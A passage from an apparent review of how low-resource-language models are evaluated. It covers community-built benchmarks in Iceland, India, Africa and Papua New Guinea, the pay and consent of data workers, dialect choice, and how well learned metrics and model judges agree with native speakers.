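| MultiWikiQA | Written by a language model | 250 | Under half | – |
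| WinoGrande | Human translation, adapted to Iceland | 109 | – | 0% |

EuroEval and Miðeind, an Icelandic language-technology company, both publish rankings of models. In one reading test, the correct answer was the country Turkey, but the Icelandic option was *kalkúnn*, the bird. Its creators had said that fluent experts translated the test without machine translation. A grammar test used transcripts of parliamentary speeches, and the note "Speaker rings" interrupted sentences that were supposed to be correct. Its makers had also deleted words to make sentences ungrammatical, but some were still good Icelandic. Anyone could have spotted the item that repeated the word for "gases" 399 times, but someone who knew no Icelandic would probably have missed the other errors.

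The study had no group of outsiders for comparison. The closest substitute is an earlier check in which crowd workers rated the fluency of 150 Icelandic items from MultiWikiQA at an average of 2.68 out of 3. Ingimundarson and colleagues found fewer than half of the items in their own sample valid, but they also considered whether the answers were right. One question asked for the parents of a man who did not appear in the accompanying article, a flaw that a fluent speaker asked only about fluency has no reason to report.

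The three annotators sometimes knew that they were reading machine translations, which may have made them stricter. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.22 to 0.74. It was lowest for HellaSwag, where they disagreed about how bad the items were, but none of them called any item valid. The study is better evidence that speakers find faults than that these faults matter, because it did not test whether removing the bad items would change the ranking of any models.

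### Health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam

*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in India between June and August 2025 in which community members wrote the questions and judged the answers. Microsoft Research India, the Collective Intelligence Project (which works on public involvement in AI) and Karya (an Indian organisation that offers paid data work) ran the study together.

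The researchers first interviewed representatives of five civil-society organisations that work in healthcare, four of which had already deployed chatbots. They used these interviews to identify eight themes for the questions, including maternal health, chronic conditions and care for older relatives.

The organisations also wanted chatbots to ask for missing details, use familiar words, reassure people without prescribing treatment and take their families into account. One organisation favoured a reassuring, slightly optimistic answer that directed the user to a nearby clinic, while another wanted complete facts with references. The organisations reported that community health workers preferred short answers, but patients and caregivers liked longer ones.

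The researchers reduced this advice to four criteria: clarity and fluency, helpfulness and relevance, accuracy, and completeness and conciseness. These criteria left out some of the advice. Each test consisted of one question and one answer, so no criterion rewarded a chatbot for asking about missing details before answering.

Fifteen native speakers, five per language, then wrote 810 questions, 270 in each language. One writer had heard that women who wear jeans at night are less likely to have children, and asked if this was true. Another asked what to do when older women at home say to breastfeed a baby immediately but hospital doctors prevent it. Medical exam questions seldom include such disagreements. The researchers' sample questions also influenced what the writers asked, as an example about snakebite prompted several questions about rat bites.

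Sarvam-M, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 each answered every question, which gave 2,430 answers in total. Twenty-three native speakers, 12 of whom had also worked on the questions, judged the answers. They marked each answer "yes", "somewhat" or "no" on the four criteria and recorded a voice note to explain each rating. They also compared the answers in pairs and chose the one they personally preferred.

The evaluators liked Qwen3 best overall and Llama 3.1 least. Qwen3 led Sarvam-M clearly in Hindi and Kannada but only slightly in Malayalam. Ratings varied most for completeness and were fairly stable for clarity. Evaluators found the paired comparisons quicker and easier than the separate ratings. Coordinators noticed that people gave more critical feedback once they understood that they were judging the answers and not being tested themselves. The paper's main text does not report how many people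 judged each answer or how often they agreed.

These people were paid data workers, not volunteers. Karya paid them 10 rupees (about 11 US cents) per question and 20 rupees per evaluation task. A worker who wrote the average of 54 questions would have earned 540 rupees, or about $6, for them. The civil-society organisations were not paid for their time, although Hamna and colleagues plan to pay them as the project grows.

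The question writers were 19 to 36 years old and used chatbots regularly, and all but one had studied beyond high school. They could describe the worries of a young adult looking after a parent more easily than those of the parent, or of a villager using a chatbot for the first time.

The study shows that a community can supply realistic questions and evaluate thousands of answers within three months. No outsiders wrote questions or rated the same answers, so the study can't show how much the community members added. It also did not follow anyone who acted on the advice, which would be the best way to learn which faults matter.

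### What users, translators and developers want

Different groups can have different complaints about the same translation. Wang, Reiter and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, collected 79,286 social media posts and comments about machine translation from 2019 to 2025. They used a language model to sort the posts into four communities and another program to classify each as positive, neutral or negative. The last two columns of the table cover posts about particular systems and give the percentage of positive posts minus the percentage of negative ones.

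| Community | Posts and comments | Dedicated translation systems | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 31,456 | +21.1 | +7.8 |
| Language learners | 23,877 | +3.9 | +29.7 |
| Translation companies | 17,435 | +15.8 | +14.1 |
| Professional translators | 6,518 | −20.8 | −25.6 |

Translators were the only group with more negative than positive posts. Wang and colleagues suggest that translators dislike language models more than the older systems, but the figures for the two kinds of system come from only 211 and 414 posts, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

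The groups also used the same words to mean different things. Developers who wrote about efficiency usually meant computing cost and speed, while translators meant the time saved by correcting a machine translation instead of translating from scratch. Developers' concerns about reliability included factual errors and system outages. The other groups cared more about whether someone could check the output and take responsibility for it.

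A model that is efficient for its developer can still be useless to a speaker. Meta interviewed 44 native speakers of 36 low-resource languages for its translation project *No Language Left Behind* (2022). A Bhojpuri speaker said that correcting a commercial system's output took longer than translating by hand. Another interviewee said she didn't need perfection, only something reasonably usable.

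Wang and colleagues' method partly determined their result. They had a language model sort posts by community, telling it that developers' posts take a technical or design perspective and that translators' posts concern matters such as workflow, pricing and careers. This helps explain why the posts in each group discussed those subjects. The model would probably also assign a complaint about falling pay to the translators, making them look more negative. In a manual check, the model had put 82% of posts in the right community, but only 73% of those from Facebook, which supplied about three-quarters of the material.

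Most of the posts were in English, and the researchers acknowledge that speakers of low-resource languages are under-represented. The study also had no category for people who simply depend on a translation, such as patients. It is reasonable evidence that organisers shouldn't let one group define quality for everyone, but it doesn't show what a Dendi speaker would want or whose complaints best predict harm.

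### Motives, burden and consent

Chandhiramowuli, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, spent eight months in 2024 with Tattle, an Indian civic-technology organisation, and interviewed 12 of its contributors and staff. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) describes two of Tattle's projects. One was a list of abusive terms in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English. For the other, 23 people who used Hindi in their daily lives, including social workers, journalists and psychologists, wrote prompts to test the safety of language models.

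Most of the contributors interviewed said they had joined to make the internet safer and cared less about the money. An assistant professor compared the payment to "a gift or a prize" but recognised that people with less secure incomes might not see it that way. One former contributor had declined to join the Hindi project because she expected more pay. Interviews with participants will miss most of the people who couldn't afford to take part.

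The work could be distressing because contributors had to read and write abuse. Tattle opened the documents only during weekly workshops of at most 90 minutes and offered counselling on the Hindi project. Contributors discussed the material in small groups, so nobody had to face it alone. People who evaluate a model's answers about violence would need similar protection.

Contributors influenced the content. They pointed out that some sexual slurs also demean sex work as a profession, and suggested a new label for those slurs. They also argued that the Hindi project should cover sexual violence, not just "sex-related crimes".

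The contributors were less interested in controlling the finished data. Most thought licensing was Tattle's decision, and those who expressed an opinion generally wanted social media companies to use the data, even for free, if it would protect people. One contributor disagreed and argued for more independence from the industry. According to Tattle's research lead, some journalists who had faced physical violence did not see online abuse as their biggest problem. Contributors may welcome a right to help govern a dataset, but attending meetings about it is also more work. Chandhiramowuli helped Tattle develop its principles on pay and governance, so contributors may have been reluctant to criticise those principles in interviews.

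Speakers of Indigenous languages hold equally varied views. Mager, Mager and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages*, surveyed 22 activists, teachers and community leaders from Indigenous communities in the Americas. Most thought machine translation would benefit their language, and 77.3% said their community did not restrict sharing the language with outsiders.

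Respondents disagreed about who should own the data. The community received 29.4% of the answers, participating speakers 20.6%, and the outside research group 17%. One respondent distrusted academic institutions because the community had trouble accessing recordings held by academics and libraries. Respondents were also almost evenly divided on whether researchers should release an experimental translation system. Some expected it to improve with use, while others worried that learners would pick up its mistakes.

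Most respondents could not think of a topic that would be dangerous to translate, but some named ceremonies, sacred songs or religion. The researchers recruited volunteers online and through people they knew, so the percentages do not represent Indigenous people in general. They still show that an organiser can't assume one community's consent applies to another.

An evaluator's consent also needs to be specific. A woman may agree to correct a model's translations so that her community can learn how good the model is, without agreeing to let a company train its next model on her corrections. She may be willing to check a translated ceremonial song that other members of her community want to keep private. Mager and colleagues recommend agreeing on ownership before the work starts, and organisers could discuss the choice of texts at the same time.

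### Labour without influence

A project can call its unpaid workers participants while giving them no influence over what it builds. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) quotes a French poster from 1968 that conjugates "to participate" and ends with "they profit". The paper argues that organisers often confuse participation with consultation or labour, and that powerful institutions can use participation to make decisions look legitimate.

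Birhane and colleagues warn that even when members have influence over a project, as in Masakhane, companies with more data and computing power could use its results to improve their own products and earn most of the money. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) makes a similar objection to companies' promises to include more languages. It argues that these promises can make extractive annotation work look like a service to the community.

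*Power and Public Participation in AI* (Corbett, Denton and Erete, 2023), a review of published research, supports part of this criticism. Most of the participatory projects it reviewed informed or consulted people, and few shared control with them. Bondre, in an essay for the Institute for Ethics in AI at the Technical University of Munich, adds that participants are often educated, comfortable with technology and easy to reach. The Indian question writers fit that description. So did many of Meta's interviewees, who were mostly immigrants in the United States and Europe and included 17 technology workers.

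Marivate (2026), in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, argues that developers now produce models faster than communities can evaluate them, and that the evaluators are often unpaid. Marivate, who helped write the 2020 Masakhane paper, draws on a selective literature review and his own experience, which do not establish how common unpaid work is.

Unpaid evaluation is not always exploitation. The eleven Masakhane volunteers were testing their own community's models and could use the corrected text themselves. The objection that unpaid work is exploitative is much stronger when a company gets free corrections for a product it will sell. If the developer would release the model even after the evaluators rejected its output, their work may still help to improve it, but they have not had a say in its use.

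### Pay, credit and ownership

The most obvious reply is to pay people, but rates vary widely. Tattle paid 1,200 rupees an hour, about ten times the usual rate for data work in India, and later shared out the money left in its budget. Karya evaluators earned 20 rupees per task, so they would have had to finish a task every minute, including voice notes, to earn as much. Tattle learned that its funder considered its approach expensive, and Chandhiramowuli and colleagues think this made funding for larger projects less likely.

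Payment per item can hide a low hourly wage. *AfriVoices-KE* (2026), a collection of speech in Kenyan languages, reports that it set its rates above Kenya's minimum wage. It paid some validators 3 shillings, or about 2 US cents, for each recording and sentence they checked. Whether that exceeds an hourly minimum depends on how quickly they work, so organisers should time a few people before setting the rate.

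Other projects offer credit. Contributors to *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual set of exam questions, can choose between co-authorship and payment at a base rate of 50 to 70 US cents per question. Authorship might appeal more to a graduate student than to someone who needs the money. *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (2026) likewise treats the form of acknowledgment as a personal preference. Authorship does not by itself give contributors influence, and Mager and colleagues caution against making it an artificial substitute for wider involvement.

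*AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking dataset in African languages, combined several protections for annotators. Their contracts stated their pay and the purpose of the data, they could skip unsuitable documents without penalty, and the paper thanks them by name.

Community ownership goes further because it lets people refuse to share their data. In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, then kept the recordings from outside companies. Birhane and colleagues report that the community wanted any technology built from the recordings to benefit Māori people first. *Translation and data ethics* (2026) also cites the Māori position as a reminder that some communities don't want commercial developers to have their data.

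A community can also set the research question. Hula is a language of Papua New Guinea with about 10,000 speakers. Members of a WhatsApp group about the language wondered whether AI could speed up their translation of the Bible, and one of them built a website to collect translations. *Vavanagi* (Olewale, Merx and Vylomova, 2026) reports that 77 translators and four reviewers have produced more than 12,000 English-Hula sentence pairs. Some of Mager's respondents, however, thought Western religion was an unsuitable subject for machine translation, so an outsider's list of safe topics could easily have been wrong for one of these groups.

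Hula speakers in the cities, who often have more money but use the language less, help pay the translators in the village. At 0.10 kina per sentence, the whole collection would have cost about 1,200 kina, which a dozen donations of 100 kina would cover. The community can afford this, but each translator earns very little.

Olewale and colleagues also propose a scale of community involvement. At level 1, outsiders consult the community. At level 5, where they place the Hula project, the community starts, designs and runs the project and controls the data. The Indian health study would probably come near level 2, where people contribute data or feedback to a project that others plan, although the civil-society organisations helped shape its criteria. The scale measures who has authority, not how good the judgments are. The Hula reviewers have so far checked human translations, because the community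 has yet to train its planned translation model.

Ownership also has drawbacks. Marivate acknowledges that fair agreements take time and trust, which slows evaluation. If a community keeps its test material private, other researchers can't easily check the results. Many of Mager's respondents wanted language data to be public, and most of Tattle's contributors favoured wide use, so organisers should not assume that every community will want to restrict access.

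### Whose variety of the language counts

The people affected by a model may speak different varieties of the same language. A Moroccan Arabic speaker told Meta's interviewers that a translation system should cover the different forms of Arabic and not favour one. The project's researchers concluded that treating the best-resourced variety as the default could misrepresent speakers and deepen existing inequalities. One of Mager's respondents feared that "experts" would try to standardise a language with many variants because serving them all would not pay.

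Evaluators can have the same effect without intending to, as when Masakhane's Igbo evaluator had to correct towards a single dialect. *Building low-resource African language corpora* (2025) describes a Kenyan project on Kidaw'ida, Kalenjin and Dholuo whose organisers paid highly proficient speakers a monthly salary to lead the work. These leads recommended contributors they knew and corrected the contributors' spelling and grammar. Such recommendations are an efficient way to find good writers, but if the leads all come from one district, their usage could become the project's standard.

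Generations also differ in the words they use. The Hula reviewers, who also administer the WhatsApp group, noticed many words borrowed from Tok Pisin, such as *ketolo* for "kettle". Teenagers in the village often speak Tok Pisin to each other. An elder may want a model to use an older Hula word that a teenager may not know. Both belong to the community, so community control alone doesn't settle which word the model should use.

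Speakers may not want a model to write as they talk. In *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of six varieties of English, including Indian, Nigerian and Scottish English, compared 100 pairs of chatbot answers per variety. Their comments often described dialect features as natural for a user but inappropriate for an assistant. One speaker of Scottish English objected to a chatbot saying "youse". Speakers of these varieties also know a standard form of English, so people whose language has no accepted standard might answer differently. Even so, organisers should ask evaluators separately whether a text sounds like the dialect and whether they would want a machine to use it.

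People who say they know a dialect may still not judge it consistently. *DiaLLM* (2026), another study of English dialects, selected two annotators per variety based on how familiar they said they were with it. The chance-corrected agreement between the two Australian English annotators was only 0.02. Two annotators are too few to show whether they used different standards or the outputs were hard to tell apart.

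Who has authority should usually depend on the purpose of the text. If a leaflet is for teenagers, teenagers are the best judges of whether they can understand it. If a school will use the text to teach spelling, the community or its education authority needs to choose a written standard first. A linguist can identify which variety a model has used, but that expertise doesn't give her the right to choose one for everyone else. If readers in two regions disagree, the organiser can report both results or ask for two versions.

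### When a speaker needs a nurse

The Indian evaluators were confident judging clarity and relevance but found accuracy difficult to judge, even though the researchers asked only whether the information seemed trustworthy. Hamna and colleagues therefore recommend that experts judge accuracy and safety using separate criteria.

How much an expert adds depends on the task. When a model translates a leaflet, a bilingual speaker can check it against the original, so a nurse is mainly useful for checking technical terms and judging how dangerous an error is. There is no original to check a chatbot's answer against. One of the researchers' sample questions asks whether someone with low blood pressure can fast for Shivratri, a Hindu festival. A fluent evaluator may find the answer clear and considerate without knowing that it is unsafe.

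Even wording a question can require medical knowledge. In another part of the study, the workers adapted 260 real chatbot questions into each language. They had trouble with one that asked which vaccines people receive along with "Penta", a combined vaccine for children. The researchers left all the adapted questions out of the evaluation, mostly because the questions lacked the context of the original conversations.

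A nurse who speaks the language can judge both the wording and the advice in a chatbot's answer. If there isn't one, a speaker can translate the answer for a nurse who doesn't know the language, but he may tidy up a confusing sentence. It is safer to have a second speaker read only the chatbot's answer and explain what she would do. The nurse can then check whether her actions would be safe.

Experts can also miss problems that are obvious to users. A doctor might approve an answer that tells a young mother to ignore her mother-in-law, even though she lives in her mother-in-law's house and can't easily do so. The civil-society organisations asked for answers that fit such circumstances.

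Organisers should therefore keep the two kinds of judgment separate. If a patient gives an answer 5 out of 5 for clarity and a nurse gives it 1 out of 5 for safety, the average of 3 makes dangerous advice look acceptable. The nurse should be able to reject an answer if the dose is wrong, and the patient if she can't understand it.

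## Community judgments compared with automatic metrics and model judges

Having both a patient and a nurse read every answer is slow, and many languages have few people who can do it, so developers would like software to score the answers. Small comparisons between software and speakers have had mixed results. Benchmark results ranked Basque chatbots much as voters did, but in Hausa, a model that speakers ranked second scored highest on five automatic metrics. Larger studies have compared software's scores with speakers' judgments on thousands of individual outputs.

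### How a learned metric works

BLEU and chrF count matching words or characters. A learned metric is a model that developers train to predict the score a person would give. AfriCOMET, which Wang and colleagues built in 2023 along with the AfriMTE ratings, starts with an encoder, a language model that turns text into lists of numbers. The encoder processes the source sentence, the translation and a reference translation. A small network then combines the results into one score. Training adjusts the metric to reduce its average error:

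error = (predicted score − human score)²

The human scores used for this training came from WMT evaluations between 2017 and 2020 and a similar collection, mostly in well-resourced languages, and none were for African languages. The metric's exposure to African languages came from its encoder, which other researchers had adapted to 17 of them. The simpler version of the metric had a rank correlation with human scores of 0.406 with this encoder and 0.344 with a general one. The best version, which averages three predictions made with and without the source and the reference, reached 0.441.

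Wang and colleagues used half of the AfriMTE ratings to choose between versions of the metric during training and the other half to test the final version. The speakers' ratings therefore contributed little to what the metric learned, but they were needed to find out which languages it worked in.

| Translations from English into | chrF++ | GPT-4 as judge | AfriCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 0.565 | 0.774 | 0.733 |
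| Hausa | 0.301 | 0.378 | 0.620 |
| Igbo | 0.424 | 0.271 | 0.616 |
| Yoruba | 0.204 | 0.446 | 0.365 |
| Luo | 0.279 | 0.246 | 0.359 |
| Xhosa | 0.161 | 0.143 | 0.146 |
| Twi | 0.178 | 0.132 | 0.101 |
| Average of all 17 test sets | 0.277 | 0.383 | 0.441 |

The encoder did not cover Twi, which probably explains the poor result for that language. The Xhosa translations had a median human score of 100, so there was little difference in quality for any metric to detect.

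### What 0.441 means for one sentence

If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a metric with a rank correlation of 0.441 will put two randomly chosen translations in the same order as the evaluators about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement is about 77% for Swahili and 53% for Twi.

The metric is also a poor guide to the quality of a particular translation. If human scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, knowing the metric's score reduces the uncertainty only to about 18, so a developer could not use the metric to decide whether one sentence on a medicine label is safe.

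The metric's averages over hundreds of sentences are more dependable than its scores for single sentences. But AfriMTE could not show how well the metric ranks systems, because it had only one system per language pair. It also left out translations on which the evaluators' scores differed by more than 34 points, and the metric would probably do worse on those.

### A metric trained on African ratings

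*SSA-COMET* (2025) describes a newer metric trained on data that included about 50,000 ratings of translations into African languages, as well as the WMT ratings. On ten language pairs, its average rank correlation with human scores was 0.626. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of the time, reached 0.625, while the original AfriCOMET reached 0.496 and chrF++ reached 0.486. AfriCOMET had reached only 0.441 on its own test, so the new test was probably easier, which would explain part of the rise from 0.441 to 0.626.

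In the same ten language pairs, the two evaluators' scores for shared translations had an average rank correlation of 0.63. The metric therefore predicted one speaker's score about as well as a second speaker's score did. But the test favoured the metric. In nine of the ten pairs, it had been trained on scores from the same evaluators it was tested against. The researchers had also deleted translations that people scored in the top fifth and chrF scored in the bottom fifth, or vice versa. Those deletions would remove some good translations worded differently from the reference, which are among the hardest cases for a metric.

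The tenth pair was Portuguese–Emakhuwa, for which the metric had no training ratings and its encoder had not been trained on Emakhuwa. The metric's correlation was only 0.327, compared with 0.487 for Gemini and 0.580 between the two evaluators. The test excluded Igbo, Zulu and Lingala because their evaluators agreed too little. The correlation between the two Zulu evaluators was 0.107, so their scores could not have shown whether the metric was accurate.

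The ratings were fairly cheap to collect. Each evaluator received about $590 for 3,300 ratings, so two evaluators cost less than $1,200 per language pair. The general models also depended on human ratings, because each received five human-scored examples before judging and did much worse without them.

*AfriScience-MT* (2026), a project on translating science into African languages, uses the metric and describes it as the strongest learned metric reported for sub-Saharan African translation. It also reports chrF, because a high learned-metric score paired with a low chrF score can indicate fluent output that departs from the source.

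### GPT-4 as a judge in ten Indian languages

Learned translation metrics can't score a chatbot's advice, so developers ask a language model to score it, giving the model the question, the answer and written criteria. The largest early test of such a judge in Indian languages, *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-4, so its figures are now mainly of historical interest. It evaluated 30 models in ten languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Telugu and Odia. Native speakers prepared 20 questions per language, half of them about local culture. One Telugu question was why a woman's parents traditionally pay for the birth of her first child.

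GPT-4 and paid workers from Karya compared 21,690 pairs of answers and scored 2,880 single answers for task quality, acceptable language and hallucinations (made-up information). Three people judged each item, for a total of about 90,000 human judgments, and GPT-4 gave about 30,000. The table shows agreement, measured by a version of kappa for several raters.

| Task | People with each other | People with GPT-4 |
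|---|---|---|
| Comparing pairs, cultural questions | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Comparing pairs, other questions | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Scoring single answers, cultural questions | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Scoring single answers, other questions | 0.49 | 0.37 |

GPT-4's judgments were close to those of the human evaluators when it compared answers, but not when it scored them one at a time, especially on cultural questions. The true gap may be wider, because the researchers appear to have compared GPT-4 with the evaluators' combined verdict, which varies less than one person's.

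GPT-4 gave higher scores than the workers and missed more grammatical mistakes. When people thought both answers in a pair contained made-up information, GPT-4 still picked a winner in 87% of cases, compared with 53% for people. It ranked its own answers 1.4 places higher than people did. People were slightly more biased towards long answers than GPT-4 was.

Despite these differences, people and GPT-4 ranked the models similarly overall. They put about 88% of model pairs in the same order when comparing answers. When they scored answers individually, agreement on the order ranged from about 71% in Bengali to 95% in Telugu. A developer could have used GPT-4 to find the weakest models but would have needed speakers' judgments to discover that GPT-4 was less reliable in Bengali.

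In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) later found that GPT-4's choices in the released file of paired comparisons disagreed with those of all three people more often than chance would predict, with kappas of about −0.19. They suspect that the labels A and B were swapped, and they left those comparisons out of their own analysis.

### High marks for health answers

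In the 2025 Indian health study, Hamna and colleagues also had two models, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, judge the answers. Both models gave nearly every answer close to full marks, while people used much more of the scale. The models' scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with people's scores. Agreement with people was weakest on helpfulness, where Sarvam-M's correlation was 0.021, no better than chance.

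The choice of judge could change which model ranked first. People preferred Qwen3's answers in direct comparisons, but GPT-4o ranked Sarvam-M's first. Sarvam-M, when used as a judge, also ranked Qwen3 first, so it showed no sign of bias towards its own answers. All the judges, human and model, ranked Llama 3.1 last.

A correlation of 0.13 is very low, but disagreement among the human raters may explain part of it. If people often disagreed about what was helpful, no model judge could have matched their scores well. The released data doesn't identify individual raters, so nobody can calculate how closely they agreed.

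### Why agreement among judges is not enough

Developers sometimes use several model judges and take their agreement as a sign that the scores are right. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this assumption with 42 judges: 15 existing models and 27 variants that they had trained further or supplied with rated examples. They used the health study's answers and 1,182 of the single answers from the 2024 study, in eight languages. Three people had scored each of the 2024 answers, so the researchers could compare the judges' scores with people's scores, and people's scores with each other.

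The table gives average correlations between two individuals. Five of the existing models judged these answers.

| Criterion | Two judges | Judge and person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 |

On acceptable language, judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, yet a judge and a person agreed far less. A simple model helps to explain how this can happen. Assume that people's scores have one thing in common, and that judges respond partly to that and partly to something else that only judges share. Then

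part shared with people = (judge–person correlation)² / person–person correlation

part shared only by judges = judge–judge correlation − part shared with people

For acceptable language, about 12% of the variation in a judge's scores (0.207² / 0.357) is shared with both the other judges and people. About 24% is shared only with the other judges, so two-thirds of what the judges have in common is unrelated to people's ratings. For task quality, which the researchers consider the only criterion with a verifiable answer, the figures are 37% and 16%.

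Mukherjee and colleagues give examples that suggest what the model judges might be missing, though they offer them as illustrations, not as proof of what causes the gap. In one, a Kannada speaker asked how to complain about a local health centre that demanded money for every service. The model judges favoured detailed instructions for filing a complaint, whereas people also wanted the answer to recognise that she might fear retaliation from a clinic she depends on. In contrast, every model judge and every person gave full marks on a question about which documents are needed to open a bank account.

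As with speakers, averaging several judges reduces only their individual errors. To measure the benefit, the researchers repeatedly set one person aside and compared both that person and the judges with the average of the other two people. They reported the results as angles between sets of scores, where 0° means perfect agreement and 90° means none. The table converts each angle to a correlation by taking its cosine.

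| Criterion | One judge | Two judges | Five judges | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

On task quality, two model judges together did slightly better than one person. On the other two criteria, Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar judges would fall short of one person, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.43 compared with the person's 0.43 and 0.44. These gaps are so small that another sample of answers might reverse the result. In this test, five model judges were nearly as useful as one extra speaker, but less useful than a panel of speakers.

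Newer models and extra training did not solve the problem on the health answers. GPT-5.5, released in 2026, had a correlation of only 0.123 with human ratings. Training made the judges use more of the scale, but they did not agree much more with people about which answers were better. The best result, 0.184, came from a version of Sarvam-M that received three human-rated examples with each task. Giving the original model up to three examples, without training, worked equally well overall. As with the earlier health results, these figures are limited because the level of agreement among people is unknown.

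### Recent judges in African languages

The direction of a model judge's bias can differ between projects. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a language-tutoring project, compared GPT-5.2's scores with those of native speakers of ten African languages on 100 samples. The speakers usually gave higher scores than the model, the opposite of the Indian results. The gap was smaller for coherence and naturalness than for teaching quality, and it was larger in Yoruba and Zulu than in some other languages. Developers therefore can't correct every judge by subtracting a standard number of points.

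A model judge may also assess grammar well but content poorly. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compared human scores for 1,238 answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model. The gap between them was smallest for language quality and larger for criteria such as factual fidelity and richness of cultural detail. Gemini gave full marks for language to all 177 answers from one model, so a developer could not use those scores to find the answers that read badly.

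Developers already use newer models as judges. *NaijaFacts* (2026) used Claude Opus 5 to judge whether answers about Nigeria in several Nigerian languages were correct. Checking a statistic is easier than judging tone or cultural detail. But Claude Opus 5 was also one of the models tested, which is another reason to have speakers of those languages check a sample of its judgments.

### Auditing a judge on 100 items

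A developer who can't read Dendi can't tell whether a model judges Dendi text well without comparing its judgments with those of Dendi speakers, the people it was supposed to replace. Good results in Hindi or English don't show that the model can judge Dendi.

Many researchers who use model judges don't compare them with human judgments. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used model judges. Eight never compared the judge with human judgments or known correct answers, and three of those eight used it on output in low-resource languages. Others made the comparison in only some of their languages. One checked its judge against human judgments in English but also used it in four other languages.

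An audit can be small. For example, a developer could pick 100 translations at random and have a speaker mark each as acceptable or not without seeing the model judge's verdict.

| | Speaker accepts | Speaker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 67 | 17 |
| Judge rejects | 3 | 13 |

They agree on 67 + 13 = 80 translations. The 95% margin of error for an agreement rate *p* on *n* items is approximately

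1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

which here is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or about 8 percentage points. The true rate is probably between 72% and 88%. With 50 items the margin would be 11 points, and reducing it to 4 would take 400.

The judge agreed with the speaker on 80% of the translations, but software that accepted everything would have reached 70%, and kappa is only 0.45. More seriously, the judge caught just 13 of the 30 translations that the speaker rejected, so it would let through many bad ones. That detection rate is 43%, with a margin of about 18 points because the sample is so small.

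The developer also needs to know how often two speakers agree with each other. If they agree on 82% of the items, the judge does about as well as another person would, but if they agree on 95%, it does much worse. Measuring this doesn't require every reviewer to read every item. In *AfriGuard*, three reviewers each checked 150 items, of which 50 were the same for all three, so the organisers could compare the reviewers and still cover 350 different items.

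### How much work a judge can save

The audit can also correct the judge's results. Suppose the same judge accepts 84% of 2,000 further translations. In the audit of 100 translations, the judge accepted 84 and the speaker accepted 70, so the corrected estimate is 84% minus 14 points, or 70%, with a margin of error of about 8.5 points. The speaker's 100 verdicts alone would have given the same estimate with a margin of 9 points, so the judge's 2,000 extra verdicts narrowed the margin by only about half a point.

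A general formula shows how much a judge could add at best. If its scores have a correlation of *r* with a speaker's, and it can score an unlimited number of outputs, then *n* human judgments become as informative about a model's average quality as

*n* / (1 − *r*²)

human judgments would be alone.

| Correlation with one speaker | Value of 100 human judgments with the judge's help |
|---|---|
| 0.13, as in the health study | 102 |
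| 0.42, as for task quality in the Indian data | 121 |
| 0.63, as for the newer African translation metric | 166 |
| 0.90 | 526 |

Even the African metric would save less than half of the human work. A correlation of 0.90 would save much more, but two speakers seldom agree that closely, so a model judge is unlikely to reach it either. Evaluators also have to measure the correlation on the language and task in question, and repeat the audit for each new version of the judge.

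Software is more useful for finding likely errors that a speaker can check first. But a random audit may miss rare, dangerous mistakes. If one translation in 200 reverses a medical instruction, a sample of 100 has a 61% chance of containing no such error. A speaker should therefore read every sentence that gives a dose, however well the model judge did in the audit.
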